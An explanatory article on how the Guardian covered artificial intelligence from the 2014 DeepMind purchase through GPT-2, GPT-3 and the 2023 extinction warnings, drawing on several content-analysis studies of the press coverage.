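# How the Guardian has covered artificial intelligence, 2014 to 2026

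## What did the Guardian report about AI between 2014 and 2018?

The Guardian, a London daily newspaper with editions in several countries, covered Google's purchase of the London company DeepMind in 2014 and a DeepMind program's victory over a champion of the board game Go in 2016. Its later coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) included ChatGPT, warnings of human extinction, and arguments over regulation, copyright and jobs. In the 2010s, the press used "AI" to refer to voice assistants, driverless cars and film robots as well as research, which makes the coverage harder to count.

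The Scott Trust owns the Guardian through the Guardian Media Group. The group also published the Observer, a Sunday paper dating from 1791, from 1993 until the trust sold it to Tortoise Media in December 2024, according to ABC News' *World's oldest Sunday newspaper, the UK's Observer, sold*. Press Gazette reported that the trust took a 9% stake in Tortoise. The two papers shared a website before the sale, so an online "Guardian article" from those years may be an Observer one. News articles report events. Comment articles are signed opinion pieces, often by outsiders, and don't state the paper's own view, which appears in unsigned editorials called leaders.

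### From the DeepMind sale to AlphaGo

Google announced on 26 January 2014 that it had agreed to buy DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded to build general-purpose learning programs. The price was uncertain from the first day. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cited reports of $400m to $500m, and said a Google spokeswoman had confirmed the purchase to the AFP news agency but would say no more. The technology site Re/code had reported the deal first, at $400m, but Rediff's *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (2014) pointed out that it gave no source for the figure. In Britain, City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* gave the same number in pounds, which was then worth about $660m.

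Either way, it was a lot of money for such a small firm. *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (Kopytoff, 2014) reported that it had around 50 employees and no commercial product. The public evidence of its progress was a research paper about a program that had learned to play seven Atari video games without game-specific instructions.

The Guardian reported the purchase on 27 January in a technology news story by Samuel Gibbs. The next day Gibbs followed it with a list of 15 facts about Hassabis, a former chess prodigy who had become a neuroscientist. The paper's first big AI story of the period was therefore about a business deal with a British founder at its centre, and Hassabis remained a regular voice in its coverage. In a 2016 interview he called DeepMind's work a possible "meta-solution to any problem". The idea was that engineers normally write a separate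 program for each task, but a sufficiently general learning program could work out the tasks for itself, so solving intelligence would be a way of solving everything else. Hassabis was describing his own company's product, and reporters at the time had little evidence to check his claim against.

Before DeepMind's AlphaGo, computer programs had played Go only at amateur level, because the game has too many possible positions to search them all. DeepMind trained AlphaGo first on about 30 million moves from human games, and then by having it play against itself. One neural network proposed promising moves, and another estimated who would win from a given position. A search procedure used both networks to look ahead along the lines of play that seemed worth exploring. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a player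 of the highest professional rank, by four games to one.

The match probably spread so widely in the press partly because a newspaper could report the 4-1 score without relying on anyone's claims. CNBC later used the news database LexisNexis to count press stories that mentioned DeepMind, and found 1,842 in 2016 and 1,363 in 2019. The match was weaker evidence for the "meta-solution", though, because Go has fixed rules, lets both players see the whole board and always produces a clear winner, and few problems outside games are like that.

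In December 2018, almost five years after DeepMind was sold, its program AlphaFold won an international contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, with the most accurate structure for 25 of 43 of them. Hassabis, a founder of the company, told the Guardian that this was "a lighthouse project" and DeepMind's first major investment in a fundamental scientific problem.

### The Royal Free records

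By that time Guardian readers had also seen a less flattering story about DeepMind, first broken by the magazine New Scientist. In April 2016, a month after the Lee Sedol match, New Scientist obtained the agreement under which the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS), was sharing patient data with DeepMind. The trust's three hospitals treat about 1.6 million people a year. The two organisations were developing Streams, an app that alerts doctors to patients at risk of acute kidney injury. But the agreement gave DeepMind access to records that went well beyond kidney disease and could show whether a patient had HIV, had suffered from depression or had ever had an abortion.

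The Guardian's best-documented contribution is a comment article by Randeep Ramesh, "Google's DeepMind shouldn't suck up our NHS records in secret", published on 4 May 2016. Ramesh also raised the secrecy around DeepMind's ethics board, which Google had set up after buying DeepMind. Neither company would reveal who sat on it. Because the article is signed, it shows that the paper was willing to publish the criticism but doesn't by itself commit the paper to it.

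In May 2017 another outlet, Sky News, published a leaked letter in which Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, wrote that the transfer had taken place on an "inappropriate legal basis". Two months later the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, partly because it had not adequately told patients that their data would be used to test the app. The ruling was against the hospital trust, which had handed over the records, but DeepMind said publicly in response, "we need to do better". Hospital staff said the app saved them a huge amount of time. In October 2017 the Guardian's Alex Hern reported that DeepMind was setting up a research unit on the ethics of AI.

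Unlike the AlphaGo story, this one is about consent, law and what a large company may do with public records, and it hardly covers the technology. A few memorable stories can't show that the coverage turned critical in 2016, though a reader who remembers these two might think so.

### What 3,098 articles were about

The usual remedy is content analysis, which counts or codes features of many articles by a fixed procedure, by hand or by software. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) is a content analysis of articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in the Guardian, the New York Times and two technology outlets, Wired and Gizmodo. It included articles in which a search term ("AI", "A.I." or "artificial intelligence") appeared at least twice in the text, or once in the title or short description. That left 3,098 articles, of which 1,249 came from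 the Guardian, 701 from Gizmodo, 694 from Wired and 454 from the New York Times.

They wanted to know how these articles framed AI. A frame is the aspect of a subject that an article stresses, such as business, research or regulation. Nobody was going to read three thousand articles closely, so software sorted them by vocabulary. It kept only the nouns, verbs and adjectives, and threw out any word that appeared in fewer than five articles or in more than 40% of them. It then weighted each remaining word by a standard measure called TF-IDF, which in its basic form is

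weight = (count of the word in the article) × log(number of articles ÷ number of articles containing the word)

A word therefore scores highly if one article uses it a lot and most others don't. The weights turn each article into a point in a space with one dimension per word, and a procedure called k-means clustering groups the points. It assigns every article to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its articles, and repeats until little changes. Nguyen and Hekman settled on 14 clusters and looked at the ten most prominent words in each to name it.

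As a check, two people coded a random sample of 210 articles by hand. They agreed with the software on the frame in 90% of cases, and the study reports a reliability score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. So the software seems to sort the articles reliably, though more by topic than by angle. An article that praises police use of facial recognition shares most of its vocabulary with one that attacks it, and the software would probably put both under governance.

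The counts below combine all four outlets. The last two columns show the share of each frame's articles that mention data bias (discrimination by automated systems) and the share that mention surveillance.

| Frame | Articles | Data bias | Surveillance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robots in culture | 691 | 22.4% | 14.5% |
| AI and research | 564 | 30.7% | 16.1% |
| Automated services and products | 298 | 19.5% | 34.6% |
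| AI and governance | 294 | 69.4% | 59.5% |
| AI, business and finance | 236 | 30.1% | 23.7% |
| AI technology development | 179 | 11.2% | 12.3% |
| AI in entertainment | 130 | 20.8% | 8.5% |
| Public discourse and information disorder | 113 | 23.0% | 22.1% |
| China, international politics and AI competition | 112 | 39.3% | 55.4% |
| AI weapons | 110 | 55.5% | 38.2% |
| AI and healthcare | 101 | 29.7% | 40.6% |
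| AI and games | 100 | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| Automation of labour | 93 | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Autonomous vehicles and robots | 77 | 18.2% | 14.3% |

The games frame, which presumably includes most of the AlphaGo stories, holds 100 articles, or about 3% of the total, and also covers chess, poker and a few pieces on video games. AlphaGo therefore made up little of the coverage, though it may have been the AI story people remembered. The biggest frame is about robots in books, television and art. Games articles also rarely raised the risks in the table. In healthcare, by contrast, mentions of surveillance outnumber mentions of data bias, as one would expect if disputes like the Royal Free one influenced the coverage, though the counts don't identify individual stories. The words that define the weapons frame include "letter", "ban" and "lethal", which are typical of campaigns against autonomous weapons.

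The number of articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, peaked in 2018 and then fell, even though OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 was in the news in 2019. Average length grew from 1,003 words in 2010 to 1,394 in 2020. Until about 2013, AI appeared mostly as a research subject or an idea in fiction, but the range of topics then widened quickly. Articles using the governance frame rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Total volume was already falling by 2019, so a general increase in AI news doesn't fully explain that growth.

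Nguyen and Hekman also built a dictionary of phrases for four "data risks": data bias, surveillance, cybercrime and cyberwar, and information disorder, such as fake news and deepfakes. They report that 1,761 articles, or 54.9%, mention at least one of these risks. The figures are slightly inconsistent, since 1,761 out of 3,098 is 56.8%, but both percentages are a little over half. Data bias came up most, in 931 articles, followed by surveillance in 756. The dictionary counts "privacy" as an indicator of surveillance, so a passing reference to privacy may count as much as an investigation.

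Nguyen and Hekman scored each article's tone by how close its words were in meaning to a list of positive and negative terms. The Guardian averaged -0.02, the New York Times -0.15, Wired 0.08 and Gizmodo 0.32. They read this as a sign that mainstream outlets are slightly more critical than technology outlets, and suggest that the two newspapers' left-leaning politics might explain it. The evidence is weak for the Guardian, because its average is closer to Wired's than to the New York Times's, and only Gizmodo's is far from the others. Their test statistic also implies that outlet accounts for only about 3.5% of the variation between articles, so Guardian articles differed from one another far more than the average Guardian article differed from the average Wired one. The political explanation is a guess, because the sample includes no right-leaning newspaper.

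The study found that 1,098 people wrote about AI across the four outlets, but a few specialists dominated the coverage in the American ones. Cade Metz alone wrote nearly 200 articles for Wired and the New York Times. At the Guardian, few people wrote more than 20 each, among them Hern, who covered technology, and Ian Sample, who covered science. Hardly anyone wrote for both the Guardian and one of the American outlets. The Guardian's coverage so came from many writers, most of whom wrote about AI only occasionally, which makes a single editorial position on the subject less likely.

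Almost all the other results are pooled across several outlets, so they may not hold for any one of them. The Guardian supplied 40% of the articles, so it must have shaped the totals, but the study doesn't break the trends down by outlet. It therefore doesn't show how many of the 84 governance articles from 2019 appeared in the Guardian, or whether the Guardian's own output peaked in 2018. The finding that tone became more critical could also reflect a change in the mix of outlets. Gizmodo's average tone score is well above the New York Times's, so if Gizmodo's share of the sample shrank over the years while the New York Times's grew, the pooled tone would become more critical even if no outlet's tone changed.

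The study's four risk categories also leave out existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. An article about a machine that wipes out humanity would count as mentioning no risk unless it also mentioned something like privacy or hacking. The study therefore can't show how much the Guardian wrote about existential risk in these years, and the low risk figures for the research and culture frames don't measure it. Any later claim that the newspaper "turned to" extinction needs a baseline from before ChatGPT, which this study doesn't provide.

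### Who supplied the stories

The frames also don't show where the stories came from. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford examined this in 2018, around the peak in volume, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, for which Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets, including the Guardian. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), a summary by the Oxford Martin School, one of the study's backers. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to brain preservation.

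According to the same summary, a third of articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the figure for academics and six times the figure for government. In their own abstract, Brennen and Nielsen describe the result in terms of sources rather than articles, with industry supplying more than any other group. This is the safer reading. An article can quote both an executive and an academic who disagrees, so a third of sources is a weaker claim than a third of articles, though it still puts industry well ahead. Some of the academics also had industry ties. In a follow-up on the most-cited AI scholars in Britain and the United States, the Reuters Institute found that the 16% with industry affiliations received 64.8% of the news mentions.

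This seems to conflict with Nguyen and Hekman, whose business, product, vehicle and labour frames together hold only 23% of articles, but the two studies differ in both sample and method. Part of the gap must come from the samples, since one study covers eight months of British news and the other eleven years of mostly American outlets. The studies also classify articles differently, Brennen and Nielsen by what prompted them and Nguyen and Hekman by the words they use. A report on AlphaGo goes under games in Nguyen and Hekman's study because it is full of words like "player", "match" and "board", even though the report was prompted by an event that a Google subsidiary staged. A report on AlphaFold would likewise go under research or health. Much of the coverage that looks like science in Nguyen and Hekman's study could therefore be company news in Brennen and Nielsen's, and a single Guardian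 story about DeepMind can easily be both.

Brennen and Nielsen objected more to how journalists handled companies' claims than to the companies' presence in the coverage. Outlets regularly presented AI products as a sensible answer to public problems, from cancer to renewable energy, and seldom asked whether something else might work better. They argued that this made AI look like a private commercial matter and played down what governments could do about it. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, appeared in 12% of articles, although that figure doesn't separate his views on the dangers of AI from news about his cars. The Guardian printed a harsher complaint from Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who called media coverage of AI "sensationalized crap", as Nieman Lab later recalled.

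It is harder to say how far the criticism fits the Guardian itself, because the main figures again combine all the outlets. The study did find that right-leaning outlets put more emphasis on economics and geopolitics, and left-leaning ones on ethics, including discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. The Guardian is left-leaning, and the Ramesh article on hospital records is a fair example of what Brennen and Nielsen describe. But they compared outlets over a single period in 2018, so their findings can't show whether the Guardian had moved towards ethics since the DeepMind sale or had always written about AI that way.

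## How did the Guardian handle OpenAI's text generators in 2019 and 2020?

On 14 February 2019 the Guardian reported that OpenAI, a non-profit research group in San Francisco with backing from Elon Musk, had built a program that wrote plausible news stories and fiction, and was withholding most of it. The story came from a developer's announcement, like much of the British AI coverage that Brennen and Nielsen had counted the year before. Anyone could check AlphaGo's score, but readers who wanted to know how well the new program wrote had to rely on OpenAI and the reporters it had allowed to try it.

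### How GPT-2 continued a text

The program, GPT-2, was a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict what comes next in a text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 8 million web pages, chosen because Reddit users had linked to them and other users had approved. Vincent points out in *Open Source AI* that the Guardian was among the 15 largest sources of that text. GPT-2 had therefore learned newspaper prose partly from the Guardian, which was now testing it.

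An explainer from RMIT, a university in Melbourne, describes the basic step. The model turns each word into a number, runs the sequence of numbers through a neural network, and ends up with odds for every word it knows. After "out of", the word "time" gets much better odds than "do". The program picks a word, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

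P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. For its published samples, OpenAI drew each word at random from a short list of the most likely ones, so the same opening can lead to a different text on every run.

BetaNews' *Fake news* reports that the Guardian, which had access to GPT-2, gave it the first line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and GPT-2 wrote a plausible next passage. When the Guardian gave it a news story, it invented quotations from politicians. Political news contains many quotations, so GPT-2 is likely to continue a political story with one, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the politician said it.

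The Guardian ran its own test, which was better than reprinting samples that OpenAI admitted to picking by hand. But the news sample it published was about Brexit, as The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* noted, and that was an easy subject for the model. OpenAI estimated that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical ones. The number of attempts also matters. OpenAI's best-known sample, a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, reportedly took ten, and BetaNews gives no figure for the Guardian's.

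### "May be too dangerous", "say creators"

The Guardian's headline, preserved in Slashdot's *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release*, was "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". The words "too dangerous" do not appear in OpenAI's announcement, which cites "concerns about malicious applications" and adds "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Someone at OpenAI may have used the phrase to a reporter. Judging by what OpenAI published, though, the Guardian attributed a stronger phrase to the creators than their own, hedged with "may be".

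Other outlets then dropped the attribution to OpenAI, the "may be", or both. The next day, the Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) kept the attribution but not the "may be". BetaNews kept "may be" in its headline but left out the creators. The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?* included neither in its opening, which reported that the program "has been deemed too dangerous for public consumption". It named OpenAI in the next sentence and ended with Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, who said the organisation was "not sounding the alarm". By November, The Verge's headline attributed the claim to OpenAI without the "may be", calling GPT-2 the AI that OpenAI "said was too dangerous to share", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous*.

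The Guardian isn't to blame for all of this. The Week quotes its report and BetaNews describes its test, but Cockburn credits neither. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had emailed selected journalists under an embargo, so similar stories could have come from the same email. The Next Web thought most of the reporting went quite deep and blamed the headlines for the damage.

The Guardian's opinion coverage was less careful. Zeus News mentions an opinion column by Hannah Jane Parkinson titled "AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse". The digital rights group EFF quoted "Brace for the robot apocalypse" as an example of the coverage that results when a laboratory shows a system to journalists but keeps it from everyone else.

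### Why OpenAI held it back, and the charge of hype

OpenAI said it worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It knew that others could reproduce the work, and wanted to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, adds some motives that the announcement left out. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said the decision was partly "a symbolic thing", a way to practise caution before more powerful models made it necessary. Cameron had also seen a Google post in January that listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar model, and wanted OpenAI to frame the subject first. Cameron remembered colleagues inside OpenAI using the phrase "deep fakes for text",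 which several outlets repeated.

Many researchers thought OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2 model for publicity. GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model that OpenAI had already published, and Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. EFF argued more carefully that OpenAI had listed general risks without a real risk assessment, so outsiders couldn't judge "just how advanced or scary" the model was. EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with computer security, where researchers keep a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it, because fake news has no vendor who could issue a fix and OpenAI had set no date for full release.

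Shevlane explains that the suspicion was hard to dispel because a laboratory that wants to withhold a model has to argue that the model can do something new, which sounds like boasting in a field that rewards new results. OpenAI was also raising capital in 2019 and moving away from its non-profit form, which added to the suspicion.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) was the best reply at the time. It argued that the academic complaint missed the point, because the public cares about what a technology can do to society, and every layperson Howard had talked to was amazed. On whether OpenAI should release the model, Howard wrote, "Frankly, I don't know," but he estimated that withholding it would delay others by a couple of months. GPT-2 was about ten times the size of its predecessor, which had taken eight processors a month to train, so eighty processors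 could train it in a month, at a rental cost of about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Withholding it would also stop small organisations from studying the model, while a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford to train its own.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that GPT-2 wasn't news, but a weaker one to the complaint about access, which was the complaint relevant to newspapers. A reporter who uses a system for an afternoon can show that it sometimes writes well, but only systematic testing can show how often, and the people equipped to do that testing were denied access.

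### From 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion

In February OpenAI released only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions, which it first said had 117 million parameters and later said had 124 million. In May it said it would release the others in stages, and it gave partner organisations the larger ones to study in the meantime. The partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and OpenAI published the average ratings when it released the full model in November.

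| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Cornell credibility score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Doubling the model's size between August and November added only 0.19 points, which OpenAI gave as a reason for releasing the last version. The scores also suggest that readers already found the May version fairly believable. It is hard to judge how high these scores are, because OpenAI gave no score for articles by human journalists.

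OpenAI also reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That fits the critics' view that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, but it also fits the view that the delay worked, since the public had only had the smaller versions up to then. OpenAI conceded, too, that it could not be aware of every threat. A better argument for the critics is that withholding GPT-2 did not stop others from building and releasing similar models. Several researchers reproduced it wholly or partly during 2019, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and OpenAI noted that others had released larger models since August. Conor Leahy, who also reproduced GPT-2, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but kept it private after talking to OpenAI and other researchers.

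OpenAI's partners found ways to misuse GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained it further on extremist writing, and it produced propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. People involved still disagree about the episode. In 2025 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting this history and said that many security experts had thanked it for its caution, Fortune (2025) reported.

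### The article that GPT-3 "wrote"

In September 2020 the Guardian showed its readers a newer model, GPT-3, and this time staged the demonstration itself. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept it on its own machines and let selected users send it text. On 8 September the Guardian published a comment article under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?"

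Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor of Guardian US, commissioned the comment piece after reading a bedtime story by an AI, according to *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020). She worked with Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley who had already got a GPT-3 blog post to the top of Hacker News without telling readers that GPT-3 had written it. Their prompt asked for about 500 words, in simple language, on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI". It also supplied an opening in which the speaker, an AI, mentions Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race and promises to convince readers otherwise.

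*How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*, in which Hinton and Wagemans analyse the article's reasoning, reproduces the full prompt. The prompt also supplied the argument that self-driving cars will make roads safer because computers make fewer errors than people. GPT-3 therefore chose neither the subject nor the conclusion, and the theme of human extinction came from the human editors. Even so, the theme appeared in the Guardian's comment pages two years before ChatGPT was released.

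Porr ran the prompt eight times, and Fontanella-Khan assembled the article from the parts she found most thought-provoking. The editors printed the instruction and the opening in a note under the article, and explained that they had combined the outputs, cut lines and paragraphs, and changed the order of some. They added that they could have run one of the essays whole, and that editing the article took less time than editing many pieces by human contributors.

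Critics got most of their facts from that note. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020), published the same day, objected that the Guardian had shown neither its edits nor the eight originals, so readers couldn't tell how much of the result was GPT-3's. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at Mozilla, said the eight essays would have been more interesting than the combined version. TechTalks' *The Guardian's GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI* (2020) estimated that the editors had picked about 1,100 words out of 4,000, and said no publication had ever asked its author for eight versions of an article. The 4,000 figure is eight times the requested length, but GPT-3 didn't keep to that length, so the editors may have discarded more.

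Fontanella-Khan said in her defence that the outputs varied widely in tone and argument, and that she wanted readers to see the range. She said printing all eight would have been "just too much". Editors also choose the best arguments when they work with human writers, she said, and the piece was representative of "what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be".

The comparison with human writers doesn't quite work. People read an ordinary opinion piece for its argument, and a good edit helps them. They read this one largely to find out what GPT-3 could do, so its failures were part of the evidence. The edited piece also didn't represent the best outputs, since no single output looked like it. The Guardian conceded some of this later that week in a follow-up article. According to Hinton and Wagemans, the article reported that GPT-3 had ignored the word limit and produced random lists from the internet.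 It also printed in full one of the eight essays the critics wanted, which plainly could not have run as a normal opinion piece. The follow-up made the headline look worse, and Hinton and Wagemans conclude that the note's claims were "somewhat exaggerated".

The splicing matters less for judging the individual paragraphs. Hinton and Wagemans treat each argument as GPT-3's own work because the arguments are in separate paragraphs and don't depend on one another. They found arguments in nine of the seventeen paragraphs. These were of varied and familiar types but had obvious weaknesses. So the article was decent evidence that GPT-3 could write a readable paragraph, but not that it could write a whole article.

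Charlie Beckett, who runs a project on journalism and AI at the London School of Economics, told Press Gazette that the result was "a reasonable piece of journalism". He disliked the "scary robots" headline and found it odd that readers learned about the humans' role only at the end. By then people had shared the article more than 46,000 times, many of them presumably without reading that far. The Guardian also published a rebuttal the same week, *A human wrote this article. You shouldn't be scared of GPT-3*, in which Albert Cahn, a privacy campaigner, compared the robot's authorship to a car on cruise control.

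Both models are now outdated. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 to train by then. The public models of 2026 can finish long pieces of work, such as writing software, whereas GPT-3 needed an editor to get through 1,100 words. Labels like the Guardian's did not become the norm, at least in the United States. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) includes a hand check of 100 articles that a detector had classed as AI-generated and 100 that it had classed as human. The check found at least one invented or false claim in 41% of the articles classed as AI-generated and 5% of the others. Fabricated quotations were among the typical errors.

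## Did ChatGPT turn the coverage towards danger and extinction?

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two years earlier the Guardian had needed a student with access to GPT-3 to show its readers what a language model could write, but anyone could try ChatGPT for free, and it had 100 million users within two months. Newspaper coverage grew more slowly. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected British headlines about AI from January to May 2023, and found 7 from the Guardian in January and 29 in May. Some of the Guardian's headlines were light or routine. The paper's examples from the Guardian are a report that Snapchat was giving every user a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, and a headline beginning "ChatGPT wrote the 'UK's next Eurovision song'", in which the Guardian asked readers whether they would award it full marks.

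### The warnings of spring 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It cited the risks of propaganda, job automation and a society-wide loss of control. The Guardian's Alex Hern reported it on 29 March under the headline "Elon Musk joins call for pause in creation of giant AI 'digital minds'". Musk was one of more than 1,000 early signatories, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed. By 1 April the paper had also covered objections to the letter, in a report by Kari Paul headlined "Letter signed by Elon Musk demanding AI research pause sparks controversy". Both headlines named Musk, the letter's most famous signatory.

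Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, announced on 1 May that he had left Google. He wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and said Google had acted responsibly, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). The Guardian wrote that his research "led the way for current systems like ChatGPT", as quoted in The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton*. The Week lists his short-term worries as fake photos, videos and text, and the loss of jobs such as translation. An article about his departure could therefore cover the dangers of AI without discussing extinction.

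On 30 May, a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, whom the Guardian had been quoting since 2014. The Guardian reported it the same day in a news article by Geneva Abdul, *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts* (2023).

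That headline has the same structure as the 2019 one on GPT-2, which ended in "say creators". This time the Guardian wrote "experts". The word is accurate, since most of the best-known signatories were scientists, but it leaves out what critics of the statement found most suspicious, which was that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed while building the systems in question.

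### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

Some of the researchers whose work the pause letter cited had already objected to it. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," one of them told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Her co-author Emily Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". DAIR, a research institute founded by another co-author, Timnit Gebru, replied that the harms of AI already exist and come from the decisions of people and companies. It said regulators should therefore concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, and it repeated this when the extinction statement came out. A critic quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* listed the neglected harms as biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and the resources AI consumes.

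The critics argue that the public and regulators have limited attention, and that focusing on hypothetical disasters takes it away from people whom AI is already hurting. This argument doesn't depend on extinction being impossible.

The organisations behind the warnings replied that people could address both present harms and future risks. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) called the two "not mutually exclusive", listed discrimination, misinformation and effects on labour among the present harms, and pointed to the institute's support for the European Union's AI Act. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the world had to deal with misuse and misinformation now and also confront the risk to human existence. He told Popular Science that it would be reckless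 to prioritise only present harms, or only future ones.

The reply is a better answer to the charge of indifference than to the charge of distraction. An organisation that cares about both problems can still publish a sentence that mentions only one, and newspapers will report that sentence. Counting articles can show whether the warnings crowded out coverage of other dangers.

In May 2023, the Guardian's comment pages published a related attack on the industry by the Canadian writer Naomi Klein, titled "AI machines aren't 'hallucinating'. But their makers are". The article came out before the extinction statement and didn't target talk of extinction. According to ArnoldIT's *AI Builders and the Illusions they Promote* (2023), Klein argued that companies call their programs' errors "hallucinations" to support the myth that AI will save humanity. The French weekly Courrier international reprinted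 the article on 1 June as *Les IA organisent le plus grand pillage de l'histoire de l'humanité* (Klein, 2023), roughly "AIs are organising the greatest plunder in human history". Klein shared DAIR's concern with what companies were already taking, but she attacked the industry's promises rather than the warnings that its own leaders had endorsed, which were DAIR's target.

### What changed in 49,120 sentences

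In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after it. They searched 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without paywalls, including the Guardian, the BBC, the Daily Mail and Fox News, and collected 5,846 articles that mention AI. The monthly average rose about sixfold, from 132 to 842, although they call it tenfold in their abstract. AI coverage clearly reached another peak after the 2018 one that Nguyen and Hekman found in their four outlets.

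They then used software to label the kinds of situation that words describe in the 49,120 sentences that mention AI. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", for example, the word "warning" marks a situation called "warning", with the artists as the speaker. Linguists call these situations semantic frames, which are different from news frames such as business or regulation. Ryazanov and colleagues picked out 19 that relate to danger, including attacks, weapons, theft and arrests. The share of articles with at least one of them rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

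That rise is weaker evidence than it looks. The average article also mentioned AI more often after the launch, 11.8 times instead of 8.8, and every extra sentence about AI is another chance to use a danger word. If each mention carried the same independent chance, longer discussion alone would have raised the share to

1 − (1 − 0.377)^(11.8 ÷ 8.8) ≈ 47%

Danger words cluster in certain articles, so the true effect of article length must be smaller, but it could still explain much of the change. A fairer measure is the share of all labels that relate to danger, which doesn't rise just because articles get longer. That share rose from 1.76% to 2.19%. The counts in the study's appendix show where the increase came from.

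| Situation, per 10,000 labels | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | 7.6 | 22.8 |
| Risky situation | 23.7 | 44.3 |
| Being at risk | 22.5 | 31.1 |
| Catastrophe | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| Killing | 9.2 | 11.6 |
| The other 14 danger situations | 99.6 | 97.8 |
| All 19 | 175.8 | 219.5 |

Warnings and risks account for the whole increase. The other 16 situations together stayed level, and neither catastrophe nor killing changed by a statistically significant amount. Journalists were writing more about people who warn, as one would expect in a spring when famous people kept issuing warnings. These results don't show that extinction stayed rare, because the software would probably label "risk of extinction" as a risk. Mentions of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans at most tasks, are another clue. They appeared in about 1.9% of articles both before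 and after the launch, but that was 15 articles in the earlier period and 100 in the later one, so a regular reader would have met the idea far more often.

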